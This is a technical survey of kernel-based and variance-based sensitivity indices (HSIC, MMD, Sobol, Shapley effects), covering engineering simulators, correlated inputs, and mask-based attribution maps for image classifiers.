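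A second method, the HSIC Lasso, selected the right five inputs almost every time. It approximates the centred table of output similarities with a weighted sum of the centred tables of the inputs. The weights cannot be negative, and a penalty on their sum pushes most of them to exactly zero. The method selects the inputs whose weights remain positive.

The next function, by Sobol′ and Levitan, is the exponential of a weighted sum of 20 inputs, of which only the first eight have much influence. With 50 runs, the first-order Sobol estimates were useless. Distance correlation and HSIC gave higher scores to the first inputs, and the HSIC Lasso never selected the last inputs. The step-by-step selection of Balasubramanian and others kept more inputs than necessary. With 100 runs, it almost always discarded the unused inputs, and the other kernel methods were almost perfect.

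These results warrant caution for two reasons. First, a formal test on one sample can miss inputs even when typical scores look well separated, as De Lozzo and Marrel's HSIC test did on the same Morris function with 50 runs. Second, both functions suit HSIC because, averaged over the other inputs, the output moves steadily in one direction as any influential input increases. On the Ishigami function, where the output oscillates with X_2, Sarazin's HSIC test usually missed that input with the same budget.

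### Two nuclear simulators

Engineering simulators are often closer to the sums than to the Ishigami function. One example is a simulator of clogging in the steam generators of nuclear power stations, where iron oxide slowly blocks the holes in the plates that hold the tubes in place. It predicts the percentage of clogging over 50 years of operation, has seven uncertain inputs, and takes about five hours per run. In *Sensitivity Analyses of a Multi-Physics Long-Term Clogging Model For Steam Generators*, Jaber, Chabridon and colleagues (2024) ran it 1,000 times on a computing cluster and computed both Sobol and HSIC indices from the results.

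To compute the Sobol indices, they fitted a polynomial in the inputs to the simulator runs at each of 75 points in time. The polynomial's terms are orthogonal, so the variance due to each input or interaction can be computed from the squared coefficients without further runs. Interactions were negligible, and three inputs accounted for most of the variance: the diameter of the oxide particles, their initial concentration and a calibration parameter. In the last years, when the plant's water was more alkaline, the porosity of the deposits took over much of the influence of the diameter and the concentration.

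The R2-HSIC scores ranked the influential inputs in the same order at every point in time, even though the effect of particle diameter is not monotonic. Medium-sized particles cause the most clogging, and this single broad hump varies slowly enough for the input kernel to detect, unlike the two cycles of X_2 in the Ishigami function.

The two sets of curves differ only in that the Sobol indices jump at the dates when the operator cleans the generator, because the polynomial fits the sudden drop in clogging badly. The HSIC scores are computed directly from the runs and show no such jumps. Jaber and colleagues take the agreement between the rankings as evidence that their analysis is robust. The agreement shows that the ranking does not come from the polynomial fit, but it is weaker evidence about the indices themselves, because they are likely to rank the inputs of a nearly additive model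 similarly.

The French electricity company EDF and its research partners made a harder comparison. In *Application of HSIC-ANOVA indices to an industrial thermal-hydraulic case*, Chabridon, Ajenjo and colleagues (2024) asked whether HSIC indices with an ANOVA decomposition improve rankings significantly "from an industrial viewpoint". They compared Sobol indices estimated with nearest neighbours, R2-HSIC with Gaussian kernels, and first-order and total HSIC indices with Sobolev kernels.

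Their first simulator predicts how far an unnamed phenomenon spreads, given the quantities of up to five materials. They analysed 2,000 runs with all five, and also three subsets of three materials to look for combinations that matter together. The second simulates a reactor that loses coolant through a medium-sized break. Its output is the second peak in the temperature of the metal tubes that hold the fuel. It has about 100 inputs and each run takes over an hour; the sample had 1,496 runs.

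Chabridon and colleagues conclude that the HSIC-ANOVA indices have a sound theory and great potential for detecting fine interactions, but they do not answer their question about ranking. They also want to better understand which interactions the total index detects, and how the choice between the plain and unbiased estimators affects that index in high dimension. The choice of estimator matters because, with about 100 inputs, the bias from self-comparisons would overwhelm a plain estimate of any total index.

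Their checklist rates ordinary HSIC as suitable for screening but not for ranking, and HSIC-ANOVA as suitable for both. That is a reasonable reading of the theory, but an index whose shares add up to 1 can still give an oscillating input too small a share.

### Reaching a critical region, or moving within it

A steam generator operator cares more about clogging above 70% than about clogging in general. *Target and Conditional Sensitivity Analysis with Emphasis on Dependence Measures* (Raguet and Marrel, 2018) distinguishes two ways to focus on such a critical region. Target analysis measures how much each input influences whether the output falls in the region. Conditional analysis measures how much each input influences the output among cases inside the region.

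The journey planner shows how far the two can differ. Let the region be trips of at most 35 minutes. For target analysis, we replace the output by a yes-or-no label. For conditional analysis, we drop the bus in heavy traffic, which leaves three equally likely cases: the train in light traffic, the train in heavy traffic and the bus in light traffic. The first-order Sobol indices are:

| Analysis | Vehicle | Traffic |
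|---|---|---|
| Whole output | 0 | 0.50 |
| Target: is the trip at most 35 minutes? | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Conditional: how long is it, if at most 35 minutes? | 1 | 0.25 |

Among trips of at most 35 minutes, the train always takes 30 minutes and the bus always takes 20, so the vehicle explains all the variation in travel time. The conditional indices add up to more than 1 because the inputs are no longer independent. Someone who takes the bus and arrives within 35 minutes must have had light traffic. Raguet and Marrel point out that restricting the output to a region generally makes the inputs dependent, which rules out the usual pick-freeze estimate. HSIC still measures dependence when the inputs are correlated, but it then also picks up an input's association with other inputs that matter.

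With an exact-match kernel on the label, HSIC has a simple form, which Da Veiga derives for any number of labels. It is the sum over the labels c of

P(Y = c)² MMD²(P_{X_i|Y=c}, P_{X_i})

With two labels, the two terms of HSIC are equal, because the overall distribution of X_i is a weighted average of its distributions inside and outside the critical region. HSIC is then 2p² times the squared MMD between the distribution of X_i inside the region and its overall distribution, where p is the probability of the region. So the analyst can collect the failures and check whether their inputs look unusual. Spear and Hornberger compared inputs inside and outside a critical region in 1980, using the largest gap between cumulative distribution functions. The kernel version extends easily to groups of inputs and to categorical inputs.

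The Ishigami function illustrates target analysis. For the version with coefficient 5, Da Veiga applied HSIC to the label "Y is above 10", with 200 runs, and found that X_3 was the most important input, even though its first-order Sobol index on the full output is zero. The output can exceed 10 only if X_3 is more than 2.51 away from zero, which excludes four fifths of its range. X_1 is less restricted, since it must lie in a certain third of its range, and X_2 can take any value.

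Critical outputs are usually rare. If they have a probability of 1%, a sample of 1,000 runs contains only about ten of them, and a yes-or-no label ignores how close the other 990 came to the critical region. Raguet and Marrel therefore also propose a smooth weight, which equals 1 inside the region and decays exponentially with the distance from it. Jaber and colleagues used this weight with a decay length of a fifth of the output's standard deviation. If the standard deviation were 10 percentage points, a run with 68% clogging would get a weight of 0.37 and one with 60% a weight of 0.007.

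For target analysis, they computed the HSIC between each input and the weight. For conditional analysis, they used the weights to change the probability of each run. Both analyses changed the ranking and made the porosity of the deposits the most influential input for clogging above 70%, although it had mattered for the full output only in the later years. In the conditional analysis, the particle diameter became negligible in the last period.

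The conditional version has a weakness in the early years, when no run is anywhere near 70% clogging. All the weights are then close to zero, and so is the target HSIC. The conditional analysis rescales the weights to add up to 1, which puts nearly all the probability on the few runs closest to the region. It returned scores for these years, with roughly equal shares for all inputs, but Jaber and colleagues advise against interpreting them. An analyst should therefore check how many runs effectively contribute before interpreting a conditional index.

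### Distributions, curves and sets

Some simulators return something other than a single number. Da Veiga tested a random simulator with five inputs, each uniform between 0 and 1, and four hidden random variables. Its formula includes the terms 5X_5 and 5BX_5, where B is a hidden coin toss that gives 0 or 1. These terms add up to 7.5X_5 on average, and the coin toss spreads the output more widely when X_5 is large.

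The Sobol approach requires one analysis for the mean and another for the standard deviation. With pick-freeze and 1,000 rows per table, X_5 explained 65% of the variance of the mean and 75% of the variance of the standard deviation. X_3 and X_4 also had some effect on the mean, and X_2 on the standard deviation. The kernel approach compares whole output distributions in one analysis. With only 200 settings of the inputs, the MMD and HSIC indices both ranked X_5 first and showed a small influence for X_2, X_3 and X_4 and no influence for X_1. Da Veiga describes the result as comparable to combining the two Sobol analyses.

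That makes the kernel analysis convenient, but the case is easy because the same input ranks first for both the mean and the variance. In Zhu and Sudret's example, where the two give opposite rankings, the bandwidths would help determine which input ranked first.

For outputs that change over time, one can compute a separate index at each point in time or a single index with a kernel on whole curves. Jaber and colleagues computed separate indices, which showed the porosity gaining influence as the water chemistry changed. A single index would have merged the early and late years into one score. Separate indices can also show when to take measurements. In a model of an oil reservoir with seven uncertain parameters, Da Veiga used 100 simulations to compute the distance correlation between the parameters and the gas-to-oil ratio at one well, for every day over ten years. The results indicate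 that measurements would be most informative about the parameters in the first 500 days or around three years after production starts.

The second option, a kernel on whole curves, gives one score per input. Da Veiga applied it to a simple epidemic model with six uncertain inputs, using the global alignment kernel and 200 runs. The growth rate of the early cases, which sets the starting conditions, had the most influence on the curves of both infectious people and reported cases. The next most influential inputs were the day social distancing takes effect and the speed at which transmission then falls. The recovery rate affected the curve of reported cases but had no visible effect on the curve of infectious people.

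Da Veiga finds this consistent with the equations, but unreported patients in the model keep infecting others until they recover, so the recovery rate must also have some effect on the infectious group. HSIC with 200 runs was apparently not sensitive enough to detect it. Da Veiga reports no Sobol indices for this model, so we can't tell from this example whether a variance-based analysis would rank the inputs differently.

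Da Veiga also analysed a simulator of how radioactive strontium spreads through groundwater from a waste store. It has 20 inputs, and its output is either the concentration at ten wells or a map of 4,096 pixels. The kernel for the maps first reduces each one to a few principal components, the patterns that account for most of the variation between maps. In 100 samples of 50 runs, each drawn from a set of 300, HSIC identified the same three inputs that Volkova and others had found with a surrogate model built from all 300 runs.

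With five components, which explained 80% of the variance, the scores separated the important inputs from the others more clearly than the scores from the ten wells. One component, which explained 50%, was not enough. This kernel ignores differences between maps that lie outside the chosen components, so a score of zero does not prove independence.

The output can also be a region, such as the part of a combustion chamber that stays below a critical temperature. *Sensitivity analysis for sets* introduced a kernel for comparing two regions, exp(−a/2σ²), where a is the area that belongs to exactly one of them. *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Spatial Sets* compares HSIC indices using this kernel with Sobol indices for whether each point belongs to the region, added up over all points. The test case is a hydrogen combustion model with five uncertain inputs, including the temperature of the inflowing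 gas and the ratio of fuel to oxygen. Estimating the first-order indices takes n model runs for HSIC and 11n for Sobol.

The two methods gave similar rankings, which is unsurprising because both depend on the same area a. The first-order Sobol index here is 1 minus the ratio of the average a for two runs that share the input to the average a for two independent runs. The HSIC version sets σ² to the average of a, so two regions that differ by a typical amount have a similarity of 0.61, and the kernel is far from saturated. The main remaining difference between the methods is the input kernel.

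The order of the inputs could reverse when the researchers moved the observation window to a different part of the chamber. For an engineer, choosing which part of the chamber to study may therefore matter more than choosing between Sobol and HSIC indices.

### When the order changes

In these experiments, the indices rank the inputs similarly when one or two inputs dominate, or when the effects are smooth and nearly additive and the inputs have similar distributions. The rankings differ when an input affects the spread of the output rather than its mean, as X_3 does in the Ishigami function, or when a few extreme outputs account for most of the variance, as in the fire-spread model. HSIC can also rank inputs differently from both the Sobol and MMD indices when the output oscillates with an input or depends mainly on interactions. That difference comes from the input kernel and provides no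 new information about the output distribution.

The engineering case studies provide less evidence than their number suggests. Da Veiga, Jaber and colleagues, and Chabridon and colleagues compare the rankings with each other, but none of them tests which one works better. A direct test would freeze the inputs that each index ranks lowest, run the simulator again and measure how much the output distribution changes. A few hundred such runs would take a lot of computing time on a simulator that needs five hours per run, but they would be feasible, given that Jaber and colleagues made 1,000.

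## When the inputs are correlated

The decompositions of variance, MMD and HSIC all assume independent inputs, but real inputs are often dependent. For example, rain slows traffic, strong wines are less dense than weak ones, and the parameters of a model fitted to data tend to be correlated.

Suppose the journey planner covers only buses and predicts 20 minutes in light traffic and 40 in heavy traffic. It also receives the weather, dry or rainy, but never uses it. Each input takes its two values equally often. It is rainy in 90% of heavy traffic and dry in 90% of light traffic, so the correlation between traffic and weather is 0.8.

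On dry days the trip averages 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 40 = 22 minutes, and on rainy days it averages 38. The variance of these conditional means is 64 and Var Y is 100, so the first-order Sobol index of the weather is 0.64. With exact-match kernels, HSIC is 0.16 for the weather and 0.25 for the traffic. The weather's nonzero scores are not estimation errors, because the weather helps to predict the trip time. However, changing the weather and leaving the traffic alone would never change the prediction.

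### What the function reads and what predicts its output

An analyst may want to know which inputs the function uses, or which inputs carry information about its output. If the inputs are independent, only those the function uses can carry information about the output. If they are correlated, an input the function ignores can also carry information, because it is correlated with one the function uses. An engineer who wants to delete an input from the code needs to know whether the function uses it. An auditor checking whether a lender's decisions are associated with ethnicity needs to know whether ethnicity carries information about those decisions, even if the lender's model never receives it as an input.

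First-order Sobol, MMD and HSIC indices all measure how much information an input gives about the output. The total Sobol index, the share of output variance that remains on average once all the other inputs are known, comes closest to testing which inputs the function uses. It is 0 for weather, because traffic alone determines the trip time, and 0.36 for traffic, because weather explains the other 64% of the variance.

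In a deterministic model, a total index above zero proves that the function depends on the input. A total index of zero proves that the function does not depend on the input only if every combination of input values has some chance of occurring. If heavy traffic always came with rain, the total index of the traffic would be zero even if the planner used it. The size of the index is also hard to interpret, because it falls from 1 towards 0 as the correlation rises, even though the planner stays the same.

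### Why the variance stops splitting into shares

For the bus planner, Hoeffding's recipe gives a traffic term of ±10 minutes and a weather term of ±8 minutes. The traffic term alone accounts for the output, so the pair term must cancel the weather term and is also ±8 minutes. The variances of the three terms are 100, 64 and 64, which add up to 228, although Var Y is only 100. The difference comes from covariances between the terms, which would be zero if the inputs were independent.

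The alternating sum does not help, because it gives the pair V_12 = 100 − 100 − 64 = −64, an "interaction" of −64% between an input the planner reads and one it ignores. MMD indices have the same problem, because each feature of the output has its own variance decomposition. HSIC loses its decomposition too, because when inputs are correlated, the average of a product of ANOVA kernels is no longer the product of their averages.

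The variance can still be divided by learning the inputs one after another. Learning the traffic first explains 100% of the variance, and the weather then adds nothing. Learning the weather first explains 64%, and the traffic then adds 36%. Barr and Rabitz show that such a stepwise split adds up to 1 for any output kernel and any correlation. They recommend always learning next the input that explains the most of the remaining variance, which they call the optimal learning sequence. For ten inputs, this requires 55 group indices instead of all 1,023. However, the split depends on the order, and in this example the optimal learning sequence attributes all the variance to the traffic.

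### Shapley effects

Shapley effects remove the dependence on the order by averaging over every order in which the inputs could be learned. Lloyd Shapley devised the method in 1953 to divide the winnings of a team among its players, and Owen applied it to output variance in 2014. Let v(A) be the share of the output's variability that a group A of inputs explains. The Shapley effect of X_i is

Sh_i = (1/d) Σ [v(A ∪ {i}) − v(A)] / C(d − 1, |A|)

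The sum runs over all groups A that leave out X_i, including the empty group, for which v = 0. C(d − 1, |A|) is the number of these groups that have size |A|, so each group size gets the same total weight. For Owen's effects, v(A) = Var E(Y|X_A) / Var Y.

The bus planner has only two inputs, so each Shapley effect is the average of the share of variance an input adds when it comes first and when it comes second. Traffic adds 1 or 0.36, which averages to 0.68. Weather adds 0.64 or 0, which averages to 0.32. The effects add up to 1, and they can't be negative because learning another input never lowers Var E(Y|X_A). The planner doesn't use the weather, but the weather's effect is still 0.32, so Shapley effects also measure the information an input carries about the output.

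Barr and Rabitz give an example where the ranking changes. The model is Y = 3X_1 + 2.1X_2 + 1.9X_3. The inputs are normal with variance 1, X_1 is independent of the others, and X_2 and X_3 have a correlation of 0.8.

| Input | First-order Sobol | Total Sobol | Shapley effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| X_1 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| X_2 | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| X_3 | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.30 |

X_2 and X_3 each look important because each carries information about the other. Their first-order indices both include the variance they share, and their total indices both exclude it. The Shapley effects divide it equally between them, which ranks X_1 first. An analyst who could measure only one input should still choose X_2, since that would remove 56% of the variance. The equal division is a convention and does not show which of the two inputs the model relies on more.

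### Kernel Shapley effects and a test on wine

Da Veiga obtains kernel versions by changing v. For MMD-Shapley effects, v(A) = M_A / G, the group's share of the generalised variance. For HSIC-Shapley effects, v(A) = HSIC(X_A, Y) / HSIC(X, Y), computed with ANOVA kernels on the inputs. Both sets of effects add up to 1 however the inputs are correlated. With many inputs there are too many groups to evaluate, so Da Veiga suggests averaging over a random sample of input orderings.

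Da Veiga tested both on a data set of 4,898 wines, each with a quality score and 11 chemical and physical measurements. After grouping the scores into low, medium and high, Da Veiga trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on 600 white wines to predict the class and identify which measurements mattered most. A second forest, trained on four of these measurements (alcohol, density, chlorides and volatile acidity), served as the model to explain. A vine copula, a flexible model of the dependence between several variables, then generated as many new correlated inputs as needed.

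With 1,000 runs, 50 repetitions and an exact-match kernel on the classes, the HSIC-Shapley and MMD-Shapley effects both ranked alcohol first. The HSIC-Shapley effects separated the four inputs more clearly, and Da Veiga suspects that bias in the nearest-neighbour estimates of the MMD blurred the differences.

Alcohol also ranked first in the forest's own scores, so the ranking is plausible, but there is no known correct answer for the other three inputs. Alcohol lowers the density of wine, so each of these two inputs may get some of the credit due to the other. HSIC's clearer separation isn't necessarily more accurate, because its input kernel gives extra weight to smooth effects.

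### Making HSIC grow with every added input

Every MMD-Shapley effect is at least zero because M_A never falls when the analyst adds an input. With ordinary kernels, HSIC can fall. For example, with a product kernel, adding an independent input that the model doesn't use multiplies a group's HSIC by the average similarity between two independent values of that input. For a standard normal input and a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1, that average is 0.577, so adding the input lowers HSIC by 42%. The input's total index, 1 − HSIC(X_−i, Y) / HSIC(X, Y), would be 1 − 1/0.577 = −0.73.

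Larsen and Alexanderian trace the problem to the function space of the Gaussian kernel, which does not contain the constant function. They centre the kernel with respect to the input's distribution and add 1. This gives an ANOVA kernel, but they call it an augmented kernel, a name that does not suggest independent inputs. They prove that, however the inputs are correlated, adding an input to a group never lowers the group's HSIC with these kernels.

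Each input now has the constant 1 among its features, and the features of a group are products of its members' features. Every feature of a small group therefore reappears, multiplied by 1, in any larger group that contains it. HSIC is a sum of squared covariances with the output, so the larger group's HSIC has all the terms of the smaller group's, and possibly more, and cannot be lower. Larsen and Alexanderian also prove that a product of augmented Gaussian kernels is characteristic, so an HSIC of zero still means independence.

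HSIC never falls when an input is added to the set being measured, so the first-order and total HSIC indices lie between 0 and 1 even for correlated inputs, and Da Veiga's HSIC-Shapley effects are never negative.

However, HSIC adds up squared covariances without accounting for the overlap between the features of different inputs. For the bus planner with k_0 = ±½, traffic contributes 0.25, weather 0.16 and their product 0, so HSIC(X, Y) is 0.41. The weather's total HSIC index is 1 − 0.25/0.41 = 0.39, even though traffic alone determines the output.

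| Index | Traffic, which the planner reads | Weather, which it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| First-order Sobol or MMD | 1 | 0.64 |
| Total Sobol or MMD | 0.36 | 0 |
| Shapley effect, Sobol or MMD | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| HSIC with augmented kernels: first-order, total or Shapley | 0.61 | 0.39 |

If the weather were an exact copy of the traffic, HSIC(X, Y) would be 0.5, twice the HSIC of the traffic alone, even though the copy would explain no additional variance. A total HSIC index above zero is therefore not evidence that the function uses that input.

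### A portfolio and a cholera epidemic

Larsen and Alexanderian first checked their indices on the Ishigami function with coefficient 5 and independent inputs, where the ranking agreed with the total Sobol indices. Their main test is a portfolio, Y = 20X_1 + 16X_2 + 12X_3 + 10X_4 + 4X_5, with normal inputs of variance 1. A parameter ρ between 0 and 1 controls the correlations. At ρ = 1, X_1 has correlations of 0.5 with X_2, 0.5 with X_3 and 0.8 with X_5, while X_3 and X_5 have a correlation of 0.3. X_4 is independent of the rest. The exact Sobol indices at ρ = 1 are:

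| Input | Coefficient | First-order Sobol | Total Sobol |
|---|---|---|---|
| X_1 | 20 | 0.85 | 0.009 |
| X_2 | 16 | 0.41 | 0.020 |
| X_3 | 12 | 0.33 | 0.026 |
| X_4 | 10 | 0.06 | 0.061 |
| X_5 | 4 | 0.34 | 0.001 |

The total Sobol index ranks X_4 first only because no other input can replace it. With 2,000 runs, the total HSIC index ranked X_1 first at every ρ, and at ρ = 1 it placed X_5 above X_3 and X_4. The first-order Sobol indices do the same, so the difference from the total Sobol indices comes from how the indices treat information shared between inputs, not from the kernel.

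Larsen and Alexanderian then fixed one input at its mean and compared the output's conditional distribution with its full distribution. At ρ = 1, the two distributions agreed closely for X_4, the input with the lowest HSIC index, but differed clearly for X_5, the input with the lowest total Sobol index. They count this difference as a failure of the Sobol index.

That conclusion depends on what "fixing" means. Learning that X_5 is 0 also makes values of X_1 near 0 more likely, and it lowers the standard deviation of the output from 40.4 to 32.8. An engineer who simply deletes the term 4X_5 from the formula, and leaves the other inputs alone, changes the output by a mean squared amount of 16, or 1% of the variance. Deleting 10X_4 costs 6%. If the aim is a simpler formula that gives nearly the same answer on each run, X_5 is the better input to drop, as its total Sobol index suggests. (The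 spread of the output favours X_4 slightly. It falls to 38.2 without X_5 and to 39.2 without X_4.)

The last test is a model of cholera in a population of 10,000, whose output is the curve of infections over 300 weeks. Fitting the model to synthetic data gave strongly correlated parameters. For example, the rates at which people drink highly infectious and less infectious bacteria had a correlation of −0.95. Larsen and Alexanderian computed total HSIC indices from 1,500 runs with these correlations, and again with independent parameters. In both analyses, the rate of drinking highly infectious bacteria had a large influence and the human birth and death rate had very little. Fixing the birth and death rate barely changed the mean curve.

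The indices of the other parameters differed considerably between the two analyses. Larsen and Alexanderian attribute this to the correlations, but the parameters' distributions also differed. They were normal with fitted variances in the correlated analysis and uniform within 10% of their means in the independent one. Larsen and Alexanderian also report that the median heuristic lost its effectiveness in preliminary tests with many inputs.

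### Exact Shapley values for product kernels

The number of groups in the Shapley formula doubles with every input. *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods* (Mohammadi, Chau and Muandet, 2025) presents PKeX-Shapley, an algorithm that avoids this growth in computation when the kernel is a product with one factor per feature, as the Gaussian kernel is. It computes the exact values for all d features in time proportional to d².

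It was designed for kernel machines, such as support vector machines, whose prediction is a weighted sum of similarities between a new point and the training points. To remove a feature, the algorithm replaces its factor in the kernel with 1. With three features and factors k_1, k_2 and k_3, the contribution of one training point to the Shapley value of feature 1 is then its weight in the model times

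(k_1 − 1) [1/3 + (k_2 + k_3)/6 + k_2k_3/3]

The bracket contains every product of the other factors, grouped by the number of factors. For any number of features, the sums of these groups are the coefficients of the polynomial (1 + k_2 s)(1 + k_3 s)···, which a computer can multiply out one factor at a time without listing every product. PKeX-Shapley saves the partial products from the left and from the right, so it can leave out each feature in turn without recomputing the whole product.

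In one experiment, explaining a prediction with 1,000 features took 2.6 seconds, whereas listing every group of features was feasible only up to about 20. Sampling the groups instead is inaccurate when there are many features. With 50 features and 10,000 sampled groups, the average error was larger than the Shapley values themselves.

The same calculation works for HSIC, using pairs of rows in the data. Replacing a factor with 1 gives exactly the kernel of the smaller group, so with ANOVA kernels the results are Da Veiga's HSIC-Shapley effects before normalisation. This makes those effects practical to compute for hundreds of inputs.

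Mohammadi and colleagues tested the HSIC version, with Gaussian kernels on the features, by keeping the top 20% of features in seven data sets and training a new model on them. The HSIC version was the best or joint best of six methods on four data sets. Ranking the features by mutual information did better on the other three, and on one of these its average error was 20%, against 100% for HSIC.

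The MMD version shows which features make two samples differ, unlike Da Veiga's MMD-Shapley effects. In one test, ten features had the same distribution in both samples and ten did not. The first ten got negative Shapley values, which Mohammadi and colleagues interpret as pulling the two samples together. A simpler explanation is that the Gaussian kernel's feature map has no constant component. Adding a feature that is independent of the rest and has the same distribution in both samples multiplies the squared MMD by the average kernel similarity between two of that feature's values, which is below 1. If the kernel were instead 1 plus a kernel centred on that common distribution, the factor would be exactly 1 and the Shapley value zero.

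### Drawing the inputs independently

The decomposition holds again if the analyst ignores the correlations and draws each input independently from its own distribution. Pick-freeze does this automatically, since its hybrid rows combine inputs from different runs. For the bus planner, every index is then 1 for the traffic and 0 for the weather, which correctly shows that the planner uses only the traffic. In Barr and Rabitz's linear model, the shares become 0.53, 0.26 and 0.21, in the order of the coefficients.

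Drawing correlated inputs independently can run the model on combinations that never occur in practice. Suppose a controller reads two thermometers in the same room, each showing 0 for cold or 1 for warm, and the thermometers always agree. The output is the first reading, plus 10 if the readings differ. In real use, the output is just the first reading. With independent draws, the readings differ half the time, and 99% of the output variance comes from an interaction that has no effect in real use.

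The problem is especially serious for trained models. A random forest trained only on wines whose density fits their alcohol content still returns a class for a strong wine with the density of a weak one, but its training data don't constrain that answer. Two forests that agree on every real wine could therefore get different indices.

Mohammadi and colleagues describe the same choice for explanations of single predictions. Common methods fill in missing features either from their separate distributions or from their distribution given the features that are present. PKeX-Shapley needs neither distribution, but it replaces each missing feature's kernel factor with 1. This treats the new point as if it matched every training point on that feature, which is impossible unless the feature is constant.

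How much the unrealistic inputs matter depends on the model. A simulator built from physical equations may remain valid for combinations that are merely rare, and independent draws are then a reasonable way to find out which inputs it depends on. The MMD between the real inputs and the independent draws measures how unrealistic the draws are. With two inputs and a product kernel, the square of this distance is HSIC(X_1, X_2). A small value is reassuring but not conclusive, because a model can still produce extreme outputs on a few impossible inputs.

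## Explaining image models with masks: Sobol and HSIC attribution

When an analyst explains an image classifier by hiding parts of one photograph, the inputs are the random numbers that decide which parts to hide. The analyst draws these numbers independently, so the decompositions of variance, MMD and HSIC all hold. As is usual with independent draws, the drawback is that the classifier has to score images unlike its training data.

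The procedure has four steps:

1. Cut the photograph into a grid of patches, for example 7 by 7.
2. Draw a random mask, which is a list with one number per patch that decides how much of that patch to hide.
3. Run the classifier on the masked photograph and record its score for the class in question, such as "lynx".
4. Repeat this hundreds or thousands of times, then compute an index for each patch from the masks and the scores.

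The result is a heat map that colours each patch by its index. Methods that produce such maps are called attribution methods. White-box methods, which use the model's gradients or internal activations, can often produce a map in a fraction of a second.

### Fading patches and hiding patches

Fel and colleagues divide the image into an 11 by 11 grid of patches and fade each patch toward a baseline value. If M_i is the random number for patch i, each pixel in the patch becomes M_i times its original value plus (1 − M_i) times the baseline value. The numbers come from a quasi-random Sobol′ sequence, which covers the range of possible masks more evenly than ordinary random draws.

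A pick-freeze design with 32 rows per table takes 32 × 123 = 3,936 runs. Each patch's score is its total Sobol index, estimated from pairs of masks that differ only in that patch. The last step interpolates the 121 indices smoothly to the size of the photograph.

*Making Sense of Dependence* divides the image into a 7 by 7 grid and uses masks that keep each patch or turn it black with equal probability. It computes the HSIC between each mask entry and the class score from 764 masks in an "efficient" version and 1,536 in an "accurate" one. The output kernel is Gaussian. The paper describes its bandwidth as the median of the output, but the practice it cites uses the median distance between outputs. With a literal median, adding a constant to every score would change the indices.

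Both methods are alternatives to RISE, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko published in 2018. RISE also runs the model on randomly masked images, and *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) gives its formula. A pixel's importance is the average of its mask values, weighted by the model's scores and divided by the average mask value. The division corrects for how often each pixel is visible.

### Three scores from the same masks

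For fair binary masks, we can write all three scores in terms of two distributions, the class scores with patch i kept and the class scores with it hidden. Let a and b be their respective means.

- RISE gives E(M_i Y) / E(M_i), which is a, the average score with the patch kept.
- The numerator of the first-order Sobol index is Var E(Y|M_i) = (a − b)² / 4.
- HSIC is one eighth of the squared MMD between the two distributions.

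The third result follows from the formulas for binary inputs. The overall distribution of the scores lies midway between the two conditional distributions, so its distance to each is half the distance between them. The MMD index M_i is therefore a quarter of the squared MMD between the conditional distributions, and HSIC with this input kernel is half of M_i.

The overall mean, (a + b)/2, is the same for every patch, and a equals this mean plus (a − b)/2. RISE therefore ranks patches by the signed difference a − b, while the first-order Sobol index ranks them by its absolute value. HSIC with a linear output kernel equals (a − b)²/8, so it gives the same ranking as the first-order Sobol index. The Gaussian kernel changes the ranking only if hiding a patch affects the spread or shape of the scores as well as their mean.

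Take a photograph with three patches, which show a cat's face, a dog and a wall. The score for "cat" is 0.2 if all three are hidden. The face adds 0.6, the dog subtracts 0.2 and the wall has no effect. With a Gaussian output kernel of bandwidth 0.4, the scores are:

| Patch | Mean score if kept (RISE) | Mean score if hidden | Sobol numerator | HSIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.148 |
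| Dog | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| Wall | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

RISE ranks the dog last because it lowers the score, whereas Sobol and HSIC rank it second because it changes the score. Neither index shows the direction of the change, so a user who sees the dog highlighted on a Sobol or HSIC map could easily conclude that the classifier mistook it for part of the cat.

Fel and colleagues offer a signed variant. It makes a patch's total index negative if hiding that patch alone raises the score, and keeps it positive if hiding the patch lowers the score. Hiding the dog raises the score from 0.6 to 0.8, so the dog gets a negative value.

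### Deletion and insertion

Nobody knows which patches a real network relies on, so researchers test a heat map by changing pixels in the order the map ranks them and measuring how the class score responds. The deletion test replaces pixels with a baseline colour, starting with the most important, and plots the class score as it falls. A low area under this curve means that the map ranks the important pixels early. The insertion test starts from a blank image and adds pixels in the same order, so a high area is better. Both tests use only the order of the pixels, so squaring every positive value in a map would not change its result.

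On the photograph of the cat, deleting regions in the Sobol and HSIC order (face, dog, wall) takes the score from 0.6 to 0, 0.2 and 0.2, an area of 0.20. The RISE order (face, wall, dog) gives 0.6, 0, 0 and 0.2, a better area of 0.13. RISE also does better on insertion, with 0.67 against 0.60, so ignoring the sign of a region's effect can worsen a method's results on both tests.

*Making Sense of Dependence* ran both tests in 2022 on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into 1,000 classes. The results for ResNet50, a convolutional network, are:

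| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSIC, 764 masks | 0.106 | 0.470 | 0.96 |
| HSIC, 1,536 masks | 0.105 | 0.481 | 1.67 |
| Total Sobol indices | 0.121 | 0.370 | 5.25 |
| RISE | 0.114 | 0.554 | 8.43 |
| Grad-CAM++ (white-box) | 0.124 | 0.497 | 0.13 |

HSIC had the best deletion score of the black-box methods on all four networks tested, and RISE had the best insertion score on all four. The error bars are about 0.004 for deletion and 0.01 for insertion, so the gap between HSIC and RISE is small for deletion, but not for insertion, relative to the error. A third measure, μFidelity, tests whether hiding a random set of pixels lowers the model's score in proportion to their total importance. On ResNet50 it was 0.20 for HSIC, 0.23 for Sobol and 0.18 for RISE, each ±0.03, which is too close to separate the methods.

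The eight deletion and insertion scores in the Sobol row, two for each of the four networks, match those that Fel and colleagues published in 2021 to the third decimal. But the 2021 experiment used 2,000 photographs instead of 1,000, and its text describes a grey baseline instead of a black one. The RISE scores differ between the two papers. *Making Sense of Dependence* most likely copied the Sobol scores from the 2021 paper and reran the other methods, in which case the comparison with Sobol is only approximate.

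### Maps that suit one test or the other

*Making Sense of Dependence* explains the different deletion and insertion results of HSIC and RISE by the shape of their maps. HSIC maps are sharp, which makes the score drop quickly in the deletion test. RISE maps are more spread out, so the insertion test adds secondary evidence early.

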